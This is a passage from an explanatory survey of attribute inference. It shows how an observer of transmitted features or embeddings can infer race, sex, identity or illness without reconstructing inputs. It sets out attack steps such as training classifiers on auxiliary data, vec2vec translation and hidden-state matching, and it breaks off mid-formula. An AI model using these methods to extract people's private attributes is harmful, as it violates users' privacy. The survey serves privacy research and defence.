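# Inferring private attributes from transmitted features without reconstructing the source

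## What is transmitted, and who can see it

Many of the neural networks behind phone apps, cameras and cars are too large for the device to run alone, so engineers often split the network between the device and a server. The device runs the first part, the *encoder*, which turns a photograph, sentence or recording into a list of numbers called its *features* (or *representation*). The device keeps the original input and sends only the features to the server, which runs the rest of the network to compute the answer.

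Anyone who sees the features can still often predict things about the user that the service did not need to know, such as race, identity or a medical condition. This is called *attribute inference*. It works from the features without recovering the photograph, so keeping the photograph on the user's device does not prevent it.

### One photograph, from end to end

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a small network to predict gender from photographs of faces. The photographs came from UTKFace, a set of over 23,000 faces labelled by age, gender and race. Each photograph enters the network as 7,500 numbers, three colour values for each of its 50 by 50 pixels. Three convolutional layers detect local patterns and gradually shrink the image. Two layers of 128 and 64 units then combine their outputs, and a classifier predicts gender from the 64 numbers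 the second of these layers produces.

Suppose that a phone runs everything up to the 64 numbers and a server runs the classifier. The phone takes the photograph *x*, computes the features *z* = *E*(*x*), where *E* is the encoder, and transmits *z*. The link may add noise, so the server receives a slightly different vector, *ẑ*. From *ẑ* the server computes *ŷ*, its prediction of the true *task label* *y*, here gender. Shao, Mao and Zhang (2021), in *Learning Task-Oriented Communication for Edge Inference*, write the whole arrangement as a chain:

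*y* → *x* → *z* → *ẑ* → *ŷ*

Each item depends on the earlier ones only through the one immediately to its left. The label comes first because the person's gender helps determine what the photograph looks like, and the photograph determines the features.

Race is the *private attribute*, *s*. Like *y*, it affects the photograph and can reach the features only through it. No part of the system computes race or has an output for it. Yet when Song and Shmatikov trained a second small network to predict race from the 64 numbers, it was right for 62% of the test faces, compared with 43% for always naming the most common race. The vector has room for this extra information because it holds 2,048 bits, at the usual 32 bits per number, and the answer to the gender question takes only one. Why training puts information about race there is a separate question, which involves the general-purpose patterns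 that networks learn.

### Three forms of the same arrangement

*Split inference*, or split computing, cuts a trained network in two. In the official vocabulary of ETSI's technical report TR 126 927 (January 2026), produced by the mobile-standards partnership 3GPP, the "head" takes the same input as the full model, the "tail" gives the same output, and "intermediate data", called features here, pass between them. An early cut reduces the device's work but yields features close to the raw input, while a later cut yields more abstract features but requires more computation on the device (Okada and Nishio, 2026, *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*).

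*Task-oriented communication*, often called semantic communication, starts from the communication link between the device and the server. A conventional design would send enough for the server to restore the image and then classify the restored copy. Shao and colleagues skip the restoration and train the device's and server's networks together, with a simulated noisy channel between them, so that the encoder learns to send signals from which the server can read the label directly. They consider it a waste of radio capacity to send anything in the image that does not help with the label. This research overlaps with work on split networks, and Okada and Nishio note that some engineers treat a split network's features as this kind of task-relevant message.

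Text can also be sent as features. A *text embedding* is a vector that a model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors, and a server can search or classify by the vector without receiving the words. In Song and Shmatikov's experiment on text, one network predicted the age of a tweet's author, and the private attribute was which of 151 users had written the tweet. Generating text takes more traffic, because the device must send a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, built a system that generates text this way with Mistral 7B, a 32-layer language model. The user's machine runs the first two layers and the last two, and a rented cloud processor runs the 28 in between. Each token crosses the network as 4,096 numbers, about 8 kilobytes,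 and comes back as another 4,096. The cloud therefore processes features of the reply as well as of the prompt.

Embeddings of photographs already leave consumer phones. Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* describes a feature that recognises landmarks in a user's photos. The phone computes an embedding of the part of a photo that may show a landmark, encrypts the embedding, and sends it to Apple's servers for comparison with an index too large to fit on the device.

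### Why engineers send features

The first motive is to reduce delay. High-definition video and the point clouds from a car's sensors take long to upload, and Shao and colleagues identify that upload as the bottleneck for applications that need a fast answer. Splitting a network does not solve this by itself, because features can need more bandwidth than the video they came from, as Eimon, Merlos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feature Coding for Scalable Machine Vision*. For example, a widely used object-detection network outputs four feature maps of 256 channels each. The features therefore need to be compressed, and the Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), which also standardises video formats, is writing a standard for this. Eimon and colleagues report that the test software cut the bitrate by 85.14% on average while preserving accuracy. MPEG issued a committee draft at its 154th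 meeting, and ISO/IEC (2026) lists 9 May as the start of the ballot on it. Under the standard, any compliant decoder can read features from any compliant encoder. This helps cities with cameras from many makers, but it would equally help an outsider who obtained an unencrypted stream.

The other motive is privacy. 3GPP's requirements for 5G networks, in the copy at iTecSpec's *AI/ML model transfer in 5GS*, have the device offload heavy computation and keep the "privacy-sensitive" parts. Eimon and colleagues go further and credit split inference with "strong privacy" because it transmits features instead of video. Researchers in semantic communication tend to be more guarded. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Task-Oriented Semantic Communications Against Model Inversion Attacks*, say that sending only task-related features prevents leakage "to some extent". Guo, Zhang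 and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic-Enabled 6G Communication*, also grant the approach some inherent privacy, but note that someone who intercepts the features of a face might extract gender or skin tone, or recognise the person. Okada and Nishio say that split computing is not inherently privacy-safe. The guarded view is better supported, because keeping the video off the network does not establish how much the features reveal about the person in it.

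### Who can see the features

An *observer* is any party that sees *z* or *ẑ* and tries to infer *s*. It may be an eavesdropper, a relay or the server. An eavesdropper intercepts the signal in transit. Over radio, it receives its own copy, with its own fading and noise. A relay forwards the features. The survey *AI-Aided and AI-Oriented Integrated Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes a drone that collects features from one device after another and sends them to an edge server, a computer near the users. Researchers usually assume that the server is *honest but curious*, or semi-honest, meaning that it runs its part of the network correctly and returns correct answers, but also studies what it receives.

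Ordinary encryption of the link hides the features from eavesdroppers and the relay, but not from a server that has to decrypt them to use them. Some designs therefore have the server compute on encrypted features while the device keeps the key, as in *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026). Even then, Apple's engineers explain, the phone in the landmark search must specify which section of the index the server should search, and that alone could reveal something about the photograph. The phone therefore mixes in fake queries and sends everything through a third party's relay that hides its network address.

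Besides the features, an observer may hold up to three other things. With *query access* it can feed inputs of its own to the encoder and see what comes out, which is easy if the encoder ships inside an app that anyone can install. It may have the encoder's *weights*, the numbers that training has set, and so be able to study the encoder from the inside. And it may have *auxiliary data*, examples of its own from which to learn what the features mean. Published attacks differ a good deal in which of these they grant:

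| Work | Observer | Features it receives | Access to the encoder | Its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Shmatikov | Anyone who sees the features of a divided model | Exact | Queries | Inputs labelled with the attribute |
| Wang and colleagues | Eavesdropper on a radio link | Faded and noisy | Queries, no weights | Images |
| Cunningham | Semi-honest cloud server | Exact | No weights | Pairs of features and tokens |

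Song and Shmatikov's setup is the standard one for attribute inference. The observer runs labelled photographs through the encoder and trains a model to predict the attributes from the resulting features. These photographs need not come from the same collection as the victim's.

Keeping the weights secret protects less than it seems to. Developers often publish their models, and *Towards Secure Semantic Transmission In the Era of GenAI* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an eavesdropper who has the published network. Cunningham's server has no weights for the layers on the user's machine, but Mistral 7B is public, so Cunningham requires the user to retrain those layers privately first. The experiment suggests that even this may not be enough. A simple attack network, trained on about 880 pairs of features and tokens, recovered 59% of tokens when the user's machine ran two layers before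 sending, and 35% when it ran eight. (The test set was small, and results moved by about ten percentage points between runs.) The attack needed no weights, only matching pairs, which an observer can get through query access or by knowing some of what the user typed.

### Attribute inference and its neighbours

Recovering tokens, or a likeness of a photograph, is *reconstruction*, which much of the literature calls model inversion. An observer who reconstructs a photograph well can read the person's race from it, but an observer who can infer race can't necessarily reconstruct the photograph. For example, if an encoder output only a single number standing for the person's race, anyone could read the attribute from that number without being able to rebuild the face.

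This matters because several defences aim only at preventing reconstruction. Wang and colleagues train the encoder to make the eavesdropper's reconstructions as poor as possible. This is reasonable because the sender cannot know in advance which attribute an observer will want, and distorting the whole image should protect all of them somewhat. Guo and colleagues make the same assumption. But a blurred reconstruction indicates only how hard it is to recover 7,500 pixel values, and the observer in the face example wants one category out of a handful. Experimenters have to test separately whether distortion protects that category.

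*Membership inference* means determining whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. He and colleagues give the example of finding out that someone is a patient of a certain hospital. Attribute inference, in the sense used here, instead concerns the person using the model now, who may never have contributed to any training set.

The name "attribute inference" has a second meaning, which concerns training data. In its report AI 100-2, the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses it for an attack in which someone who already knows part of a training record extracts a sensitive attribute they were missing. NIST reserves "property inference" for facts about a training set as a whole, such as the share of people in it with a given attribute. Neither attack involves intercepted features, and neither is meant below.

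### Mutual information

The usual measure of how much *z* reveals about *s* is *mutual information*, written *I*(*z*;*s*). It is the average number of bits by which seeing *z* reduces uncertainty about *s*. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Take an attribute with two values, each true of half the users, and suppose the features boil down to a single signal, "A" or "B". Before seeing it, the observer faces one full bit of uncertainty. If the signal always matches the attribute, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the signal is itself a coin toss, the observer learns nothing and it is 0. Now let the signal be right nine times in ten, whichever value is true. The uncertainty that remains is

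−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. The observer's best guess has meanwhile gone from 50% correct to 90%, which shows that half a bit can be a serious leak.

The features depend on the attribute only through the photograph, so the encoder can lose information about race but cannot add any, and *I*(*z*;*s*) can never exceed *I*(*x*;*s*). For the same reason, noise on the link can only reduce that information further. Shao and colleagues use mutual information to train their encoder, rewarding a high *I*(*ẑ*;*y*) so that the server can predict the label, and penalising a high *I*(*ẑ*;*x*) so that the message stays short. No term in that objective refers to *s*, so training removes information about race only to the extent that shortening the message happens to remove it.

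Mutual information is an average, so it can also hide large differences in how much is leaked about each user. With the same two-valued attribute, an encoder that revealed it fully for one user in ten and not at all for the rest would leak only 0.1 bits.

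## Why features made for one task reveal other attributes

Suppose an input *x* consists of 1,000 independent fair bits, each as likely to be 0 as 1. The private attribute *s* is the first bit, and the encoder outputs that bit and nothing else, so *z* = *s*. The observer then knows the attribute with certainty. It knows nothing about the other 999 bits, so it guesses the whole input correctly with probability 2⁻⁹⁹⁹, against 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ without the features. Guessing bit by bit, it gets the first one right and half of the others on average, which makes

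(1 + 999/2) / 1,000 = 50.05%

of the input, where coin tosses would get 50%. A test of reconstruction would rate this encoder as almost perfectly private, although it reveals the attribute completely.

Conversely, an encoder that withheld the first bit and sent the other 999 would let the observer restore 99.95% of the input on average but learn nothing about *s*.

A gender classifier's features can also reveal race, even if its engineers did not intend them to. This can happen because the task label is statistically related to the other attribute, because a pattern that helps with the task correlates with it, or because the network's early layers detect general patterns that are useful for many tasks.

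### What the task label reveals by itself

To get a prediction, a user has to let the server learn the task label and whatever the label reveals about other attributes. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) calls this *fundamental leakage* and defines it, for an attribute *s*, as the accuracy of an observer's best guess from the true label *y* alone. If the server can predict the label perfectly from the features, no encoder can reduce the observer's accuracy below that level.

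Stadler and colleagues take their example from LFWA+, a set of 13,143 photographs of faces with yes-or-no labels such as "Smiling" and "Attractive". The labels "Attractive" and "Male" have a correlation of −0.31, so the men in the set are less likely than the women to be labelled "Attractive". An app that rates attractiveness therefore also gives its operator a hint about gender, or at least about gender as the labellers perceived it. The size of the hint depends on how common the two labels are. If each applied to half the photographs, the operator's accuracy in guessing gender would rise from 50% to 65%. Stadler and colleagues measured only a small increase, but they point out that the same thing happens with every attribute that correlates with the label, and that no provider could list all of these for its users.

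Some task labels determine a private attribute. A face recognition system predicts who someone is, and in any dataset that records one gender per person, identity determines gender. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested embeddings from a network trained to tell people apart but never trained on gender. A classifier predicted gender from these embeddings with 95.8% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on women and on men. The people tested were not in the classifier's training data, so it must have found a pattern common to many faces instead of recognising individuals.

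The task label usually accounts for only part of what leaks. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated that part from the rest using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task label was whether the image showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The private attribute was whether it showed a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. Tubes appear in 39% of the images with a collapsed lung and in 1% of the others, so an observer can infer a lot about the tube from the diagnosis alone.

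The observer's score is the AUROC, the probability of ranking a random image with a tube above a random image without one, counting ties as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An observer who knew only the diagnosis would score 0.886, while one who saw only the features from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, scored 0.934. Comparing images with the same diagnosis is more informative, because the diagnosis cannot help the observer there, and the observer who saw the features still scored 0.870. The evidence is limited for patients without a collapsed lung, because only 170 of their images had a tube.

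### Patterns that help with the task

A prediction can reveal an attribute because the attribute helps make the prediction, as the same X-rays show. Tubes mostly appear in patients with a collapsed lung, so a classifier can do well at finding collapsed lungs by detecting tubes, a shortcut radiology researchers had already documented. In the X-ray study, He and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the diagnosis from RAD-DINO's features, then checked how well its score ranked images by the presence of a tube. The AUROC was 0.909, compared with 0.886 for the true diagnosis, so the classifier's score was a better guide to whether a patient had been treated with a tube than the diagnosis itself.

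A model can in principle avoid a shortcut of this kind, because a collapsed lung is visible without the tube. Sometimes the useful pattern is harder to separate from the private one. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) examines features that identify people by their behaviour, such as how they type, walk, speak or move their eyes. The timing and pressure that identify someone typing on a touchscreen or keyboard also depend on their body. Any change that made demographic traits harder to read from these features also damaged the information the system needed to identify people. In voice features, by contrast, the demographic information sat in a separate part of the vector, and removing it left identity intact. How much a set of features leaked at the start was a poor predictor of how much of the leak could be removed.

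Song and Shmatikov suggest, but do not prove, that there may be no set of features that accurately determines the gender of a face without also determining race or identity.

### Overlearning

A gender classifier's features can reveal race even though the two attributes are nearly unrelated, so neither a telling label nor an obvious shortcut explains the result. Song and Shmatikov use the term *overlearning* for cases where a model learns to recognise attributes that are not part of its training objective. They tested for it in seven experiments on medical records, photographs and text, including the one with gender and race. In all seven, the observer had the features from the last layer before the classifier.

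| Dataset | Task label | Private attribute | Cramér's V | Majority baseline | Observer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Mortality index above zero | Age, in nine ranges | 0.149 | 16.00% | 32.52% |
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 0.035 | 42.52% | 62.18% |
| FaceScrub | Gender | Identity (500 people) | 0.044 | 1.42% | 33.65% |
| Places365 | Indoor or outdoor | Type of scene (365) | 0.052 | 1.37% | 31.03% |
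| Twitter | Author's age | Author (151) | 0.134 | 6.93% | 38.46% |
| Yelp | Review score | Author (137) | 0.033 | 15.88% | 33.09% |
| PIPA | Identity | Whether two faces come from one photo | none given | 68.50% | 87.95% |

The majority baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, and the observer beat it in every row. Cramér's V measures the association between two sets of categories, from 0 (no association) to 1 (one determines the other). Song and Shmatikov report it to show that the task label could not have revealed the attribute.

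That argument works for UTKFace. An association of 0.035 means that gender is almost useless for predicting race, so the label cannot explain a rise of 20 percentage points. The figure of 0.044 reported for FaceScrub looks wrong. Each person in the set has one gender, so identity determines gender, and the standard formula would give 1. The result still holds, because an observer who knew only the gender could make just two different guesses about identity, one for men and one for women, and neither could be right for more than 1.42% of the photographs. The label could therefore raise the observer's accuracy to 2.84% at most, and the features raised it to 33.65%. Places365 has the same structure, since a kitchen is always indoors, and the same reasoning gives a maximum of 2.74%, compared with the observed 31.03%.

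Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on UTKFace photographs of a single race and then ran them on faces of four races. An observer could infer race from the features with an accuracy of 61.95% when the encoder had trained only on White faces, 61.99% for Black faces, 60.85% for Asian faces and 60.81% for Indian faces, compared with 62.18% for the ordinary classifier. Race never varied in the training photographs, so these networks cannot have used it to predict gender or learned it as a category. They must have learned to detect differences among faces that also vary by race.

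Those differences seem to enter in the early layers. In an earlier short paper, *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, Shmatikov and Song plotted the features of a gender classifier layer by layer. The top layer grouped the faces by gender, while lower layers also separated them by race. Shmatikov and Song attributed this to spare capacity, because networks large enough to memorise random labels can hold much more information than a simple task needs. Spare capacity explains how the extra information can fit, but not why training would put it there.

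Song and Shmatikov's later comparison of layers gives a better explanation. They trained one network to predict gender and another to predict the private attribute, then compared them using linear centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one layer match those in another. The lower layers of the two networks were very similar, and became so early in training. Networks that classify faces apparently start by learning much the same low-level patterns, whatever attribute they are trained to predict. On FaceScrub, even the upper layers of the gender and identity networks were similar.

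They conjecture that varied data keeps training from settling on simpler features. Earlier theoretical work had shown that very large networks tend to find simple solutions when each class contains few distinct kinds of example. A class such as "women" that contains hundreds of different people may need richer features, which happen to distinguish the people too. To test this, they trained one gender classifier on photographs of 50 people and another on the same number of photographs of 500 people. The features of the 50-person network stayed closer to those of an untrained network, which fits the conjecture. But for the conjecture to hold, the 500-person network must also leak more about identity, and the comparison measures only how far the features moved during training.

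### Cutting later

If the early layers hold general patterns, a natural remedy is to run more layers on the device and transmit only the late, task-specific features. This helps against reconstruction. Cunningham notes earlier work on split networks in which the input was much harder to rebuild from deeper layers, and the experiment with Mistral 7B suggests the same for text.

Cutting the network at a later layer can make the photograph unrecoverable while leaving its attributes about as easy to infer. Song and Shmatikov measured all their accuracies at the last layer before the classifier, the latest cut that still leaves the server something to compute. Stadler and colleagues compared that layer with two early convolutional layers in a network trained on LFWA+. The early layers revealed slightly more about the attributes, but the differences were not significant.

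Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, traced the information through to the output. They gave vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, an image and asked whether it contained a certain object. The researchers then tried to tell whether the image contained a person, although the question had not mentioned people. A linear classifier using the best internal layer of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 94% on a measure where always giving the same answer would score 50%.

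The model's output is a list of scores, called logits, one for each word or piece of a word that could come next. The classifier did no better than chance when it used only the scores for "yes" and "no". It reached 73% with around 75 of the highest scores, and 92% with around 500, almost as good as with the internal layer. When the experimenters hid all but the top 20 scores for each query, as some commercial services do, it reached only 52% to 58%. The final layer still contained the information about people, and limiting how many scores the observer could see protected it.

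### Sending fewer numbers

That result is a reason to transmit less, but doing so may not hide private attributes, because they take few bits to encode. Stating which of four races someone belongs to takes at most two bits, and singling out one person among 500 takes about nine. Designers of compact encoders already transmit less to save bandwidth, and *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) explores compressing face embeddings to 64 numbers partly for privacy. But Song and Shmatikov's observer inferred race from features that were also only 64 numbers long.

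Shortening the vector further eventually removes attributes, but it also removes information the task needs. Öztürk and colleagues describe an earlier method that deletes the parts of a face embedding that are most informative about the attribute. Deleting parts in random order removed as much attribute information, which suggests that the information is spread widely across the embedding rather than concentrated in a few coordinates. They also cite a case in which shrinking a face embedding to 16 numbers reduced the share of genuine matches accepted from 71.3% to 59.8%, at a setting that accepted one impostor in a thousand.

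A device can also send less by keeping the same number of features but setting most of them to zero. It then transmits only the largest values and their positions. Some researchers have argued that this *sparsity* protects privacy as well as saving bandwidth. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) tested the claim on photographs of faces in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*. They cut an image network called ResNet-18 about halfway, where it produces 4,608 numbers, and kept the largest 5%. They also tried sending only the positions, to find out which part of the message mattered. Their observer trained a decoder to turn each message into a picture of a face, and a face recognition system then searched for that person in a gallery of 211 people.

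| What the device sends | Approximate size | Correct person ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 73,700 bits | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, values and positions | 5,000 bits | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 1,300 bits | 24.5% |
| Random positions | 1,300 bits | 0.6% |

(The sizes follow from the formula that Hoefler and colleagues give for the cost per number.)

Making the message 56 times shorter cut the observer's success by only about a third. Once the observer had the positions of the units, their values added almost nothing, because which units respond most strongly depends on the face. Little of the observer's success came from familiarity with the people in the gallery. When the experimenters trained the decoder on entirely different people, it still identified 20.8% from positions alone, compared with 0.47% for a random guess.

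This observer recognised people from rough reconstructions. The decoder cannot add information to the message, so the best possible classifier working directly from the features would do at least as well. A system that encrypts the values or adds noise to them, but sends the positions openly because it treats them as harmless data for the decompressor, would still leak most of this information.

### Encoders trained for many tasks

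Song and Shmatikov mostly studied small networks, each trained for one task. Many current systems instead use a large pretrained encoder, often called a foundation model, whose features are meant to support tasks its developers did not know about in advance. Fedzechkina and colleagues observe that because these encoders are trained to learn general patterns, there is no definite target for deciding which information is irrelevant. They also point to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so tend to carry forward information that later layers might otherwise discard.

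Encoders trained in quite different ways also produce features that reveal other attributes. Besides the X-rays, He and colleagues tested four general image encoders on 85 pairs of facial attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task label and the other as the private attribute. CLIP and SigLIP had learned by matching pictures with text, DINOv2 by matching its outputs to those of a second copy of itself, and MAE by filling in hidden parts of images. Among photographs with the same task label, the observer's average AUROC for the private attribute works out at roughly 0.9 for each encoder. Most of these attributes, such as smiling, are not sensitive, so they stand in for ones that are.

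The choice of encoder can still greatly affect how much the features reveal. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) compares five encoders for brain scans, none of which had been trained on the patient's sex. On one dataset, a classifier inferred sex with a balanced accuracy of 68% from the least revealing encoder's features and 91% from the most revealing encoder's. On another, the range was 69% to 95%. The encoders ranked differently by how easily an observer could link two scans of the same person, so an engineer who picked an encoder because it made scans hard to link might get one that reveals more about sex.

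*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested whether attribute leakage from these large models is linked to memorisation of training data. Using chest X-rays and three pretrained encoders, it examined whether the patients whose age, sex or race the features encoded most strongly were also the easiest to identify as part of a training set. In all 72 comparisons on the main dataset, the association was statistically equivalent to zero. Removing most of the easily readable demographic information also left membership inference as successful as before, which suggests that fixing one problem will not fix the other. The training sets were those of small classifiers on top of the encoders, so the study does not rule out memorisation inside the encoders themselves.

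Leaks from pretrained encoders are also easy to miss. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) plots the features of one such model in two dimensions and finds no clear grouping by the patients' attributes. Simple classifiers nevertheless predicted sex and age better than chance from every model in the study. A small neural network could also predict race, but a nearest-neighbour classifier did little better than chance on race for almost all the models, and a linear classifier failed for some.

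## How an observer infers the attribute

The standard attack is ordinary supervised learning. Song and Shmatikov describe the procedure in a few lines of pseudocode, which come to four steps:

1. Collect auxiliary pairs (*x*, *s*), inputs whose attribute the observer already knows.
2. Run every *x* through the encoder to get pairs (*E*(*x*), *s*).
3. Train a classifier on these pairs to predict *s* from the features.
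4. Apply the classifier to the features *z* intercepted from a victim.

Only the last step involves the victim. Until then the observer works with its own data and can take as long as it likes. The observer's classifier can be small. In the experiment where a gender classifier's features revealed race, the observer's classifier had two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. The observer's auxiliary set contained about 9,000 labelled faces, half as many as the encoder's training set.

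The attribute can also be a relationship between two inputs. For the PIPA photographs, which came from public Flickr albums, the classifier took the features of two faces and predicted whether both were cropped from the same photo. An observer could use such a classifier to infer which people had been together.

Real observers may have few labels, data from the wrong population or no access to the encoder. Each of these makes the attack harder, but none reliably stops it. (Nor does training the encoder to hide the attribute, because the observer can add a step that partly undoes this.)

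### Few labels

Labels are usually the hardest thing for an observer to obtain. Anyone can download a million sentences, but finding out who wrote them, or whether the writer was ill, takes work. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, therefore gave their observer only 10 to 50 labelled examples per class.

Song and Raghunathan trained sentence encoders on 40 million sentences from a collection of books, and treated a sentence's author as the private attribute. The observer had to choose among 100 to 800 authors whose books the encoders had not been trained on, using a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of a few labelled sentences. For comparison, they trained a neural network on the words of the same sentences. A guess counted as a success if the right author was among the five best guesses. By that measure, the observer succeeded 1.5 to 3 times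 as often with these embeddings as with the neural network or other kinds of sentence embedding.

The vector was more useful than the text it came from because the encoder had already learned from 40 million sentences how sentences differ, while the network trained on the words had to learn this from a few thousand. The training method also made authorship easier to infer, because it pushed neighbouring sentences towards similar vectors and unrelated ones apart. Neighbouring sentences nearly always have the same author, so the encoder learned to place an author's sentences close together without author labels.

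Reusing existing networks reduces the number of labelled examples an observer needs for other kinds of input too. Song and Shmatikov took the lower layers of their trained models and fine-tuned them to predict the private attribute, using 2% to 10% as much data as the original training set. This requires access to the encoder's weights. On six of the seven datasets, the fine-tuned models were more accurate at every sample size than models trained from scratch on the same data. The largest gain was 15 percentage points, for recognising people in FaceScrub. On the seventh dataset, medical records, reuse made little difference.

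Much of the later work on text embeddings has concentrated on reconstruction. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from commercial embeddings. For one model, text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and leading or trailing spaces. They caution that this does not measure how often an observer could infer a sensitive attribute. A classifier might infer an illness from a sentence that does not mention it, even though recovering that sentence would not reveal the illness.

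Researchers have also inferred attributes from the vectors inside large language models. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise hospital notes and trained classifiers on its vectors to predict the patient's recorded race, which was not among the fields in the prompt. They tested two vectors that a system might store, the hidden state of the prompt's last token and the average of the hidden states over all its tokens. After they trained the model so that classifiers could predict race from the last-token vector hardly better than chance, classifiers using the average still did substantially better. An observer's success can therefore depend on which vector it obtains.

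Some recent language models also compress the conversation into a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size block of numbers that every new token updates. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, gave an observer a small, noisy part of this state. Classifiers trained on labelled histories could infer personal attributes of writers who were not in the training data. The observer could also infer private facts after the conversation had turned to public topics. The researchers invented the private histories or took them from a synthetic collection, so the success rate for real users could differ.

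### Data from another population

The observer's examples need not come from the same dataset as the victim's input, although Song and Shmatikov used one dataset at a time in their experiments. *ML-Doctor* (2021), a comparison of several kinds of attack on machine-learning models, distinguishes an observer who holds part of the encoder's training data from one who has a separate "shadow" dataset, but both follow the same steps.

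A different population can mislead the classifier even if the features look exactly the same for people with the same attribute. Suppose half the observer's examples have a medical condition and half do not, and a certain feature pattern is nine times as common among those who have it. A classifier trained on these examples will correctly learn that someone with the pattern has a 90% chance of having the condition. Now suppose that only 5% of the app's users have it. Among users with the pattern, the true share is

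(9 × 0.05) / (9 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 32%,

so most of the people the classifier flags will be healthy. An observer who knows how common the condition is among users can make this correction too. The features are just as informative as before, but the observer has less reason for confidence about any one person.

Features that themselves look different in the new population are harder to correct for. Song and Raghunathan's best evidence on this concerns recovering words rather than attributes. Their observer learned to list the words in a sentence from its embedding, training on either other sentences from books or four times as many sentences from Wikipedia. The F1 score, which combines the share of guessed words that are right with the share of true words found, was lower with Wikipedia. It fell only from 74.3% to 72.3% for embeddings from the language model ALBERT, and from 59.8% to 55.3% for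 the older model BERT. Similarly, Hoefler and colleagues found that an observer could still identify many people from sparse face features after training its decoder on entirely different faces. Both results suggest that a change of population weakens the attack without stopping it, though the loss could be larger for an attribute that appears differently in each group.

### No access to the encoder

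Without the encoder, the observer cannot carry out step 2. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), which proposes sending encoded vectors in place of sensitive records, points out that an attacker might hold the vectors and a list of people's attributes but have no key to match them. Without that key, the attacker could not train a classifier to predict the attributes from the vectors.

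If the encoder is published, the observer only needs to identify it. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) presents a way to identify the embedding model behind a search system using only the system's public interface.

An observer who doesn't know the encoder but has enough of its vectors can try to translate them into those of a known encoder. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that learns this translation without any pairs of vectors known to represent the same text. It relies on the idea that different text encoders place the same meanings in similar positions relative to one another, even though the coordinates differ. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors that the second network can't distinguish. The translator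 must also keep similar vectors similar, and roughly recover the original vector when it translates there and back.

After translating the victim's vector, the observer embeds the names of candidate attributes with the known encoder and picks those closest to the translated vector by *cosine similarity*, a measure of how closely two vectors align. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Jha and colleagues tried this on 8,192 patient records, with 2,673 disease descriptions as candidates. They counted a success if any of the ten closest descriptions applied to the patient.

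For the 14 pairs of encoders built on different base networks, the success rate was between 9% and 36%. Comparing the vectors without translating them gave 3% to 20%. An observer with the right encoder would have scored 76% to 100%, so hiding the encoder removed most of the leak.

In each of the other six pairs, both models were built on BERT. For all six, comparing embeddings directly worked better than translating them first with vec2vec, and it succeeded for 40% to 98% of patients. A company that adapts a popular base network and keeps the result secret may therefore gain little protection from the secrecy.

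Translation also needs many vectors. The main experiments used a million from each encoder. In a separate test, 50,000 from the unknown encoder worked almost as well, but with 10,000 the translator nearly always failed to match a vector to its counterpart. The method therefore suits someone who runs a server or has stolen a database, but an eavesdropper on one phone would probably never collect enough vectors to use it.

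### Matching hidden states to a list of words

An observer who can query the encoder may not need labelled pairs. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, consider a language model whose layers are divided among several computers. For each token of the user's prompt, one computer receives a *hidden state*, the vector that the earlier layers produced for that token. An observer at that computer has a list of candidate words, such as drug names, and wants to know which of them is in the prompt. The observer uses a few queries to obtain the candidates' hidden states at the same layer, then looks for the best match with the hidden states received from the prompt.

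One reason comparing hidden states directly fails is that a few directions dominate them. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, because both have a large first coordinate. Without that coordinate, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0. Hidden states behave much the same way, so at some layers every token looks like every other token.

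The attack, called IR-AIA, therefore removes the dominant directions. It puts the hidden states of the prompt's *m* tokens into a matrix *E* with *m* rows and *d* columns, and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the rows are largest. If *U*ᵣ holds the top *r* of these directions as columns, removing them leaves

*E*ᵣ = *E* − *E* *U*ᵣ *U*ᵣᵀ.

To choose *r*, the attack measures how evenly the remaining variation is spread. Writing λ₁, …, λ_d for the eigenvalues of *E*ᵣᵀ*E*ᵣ/*m*, which are the amounts of variation along each direction, it computes the *participation ratio*

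PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

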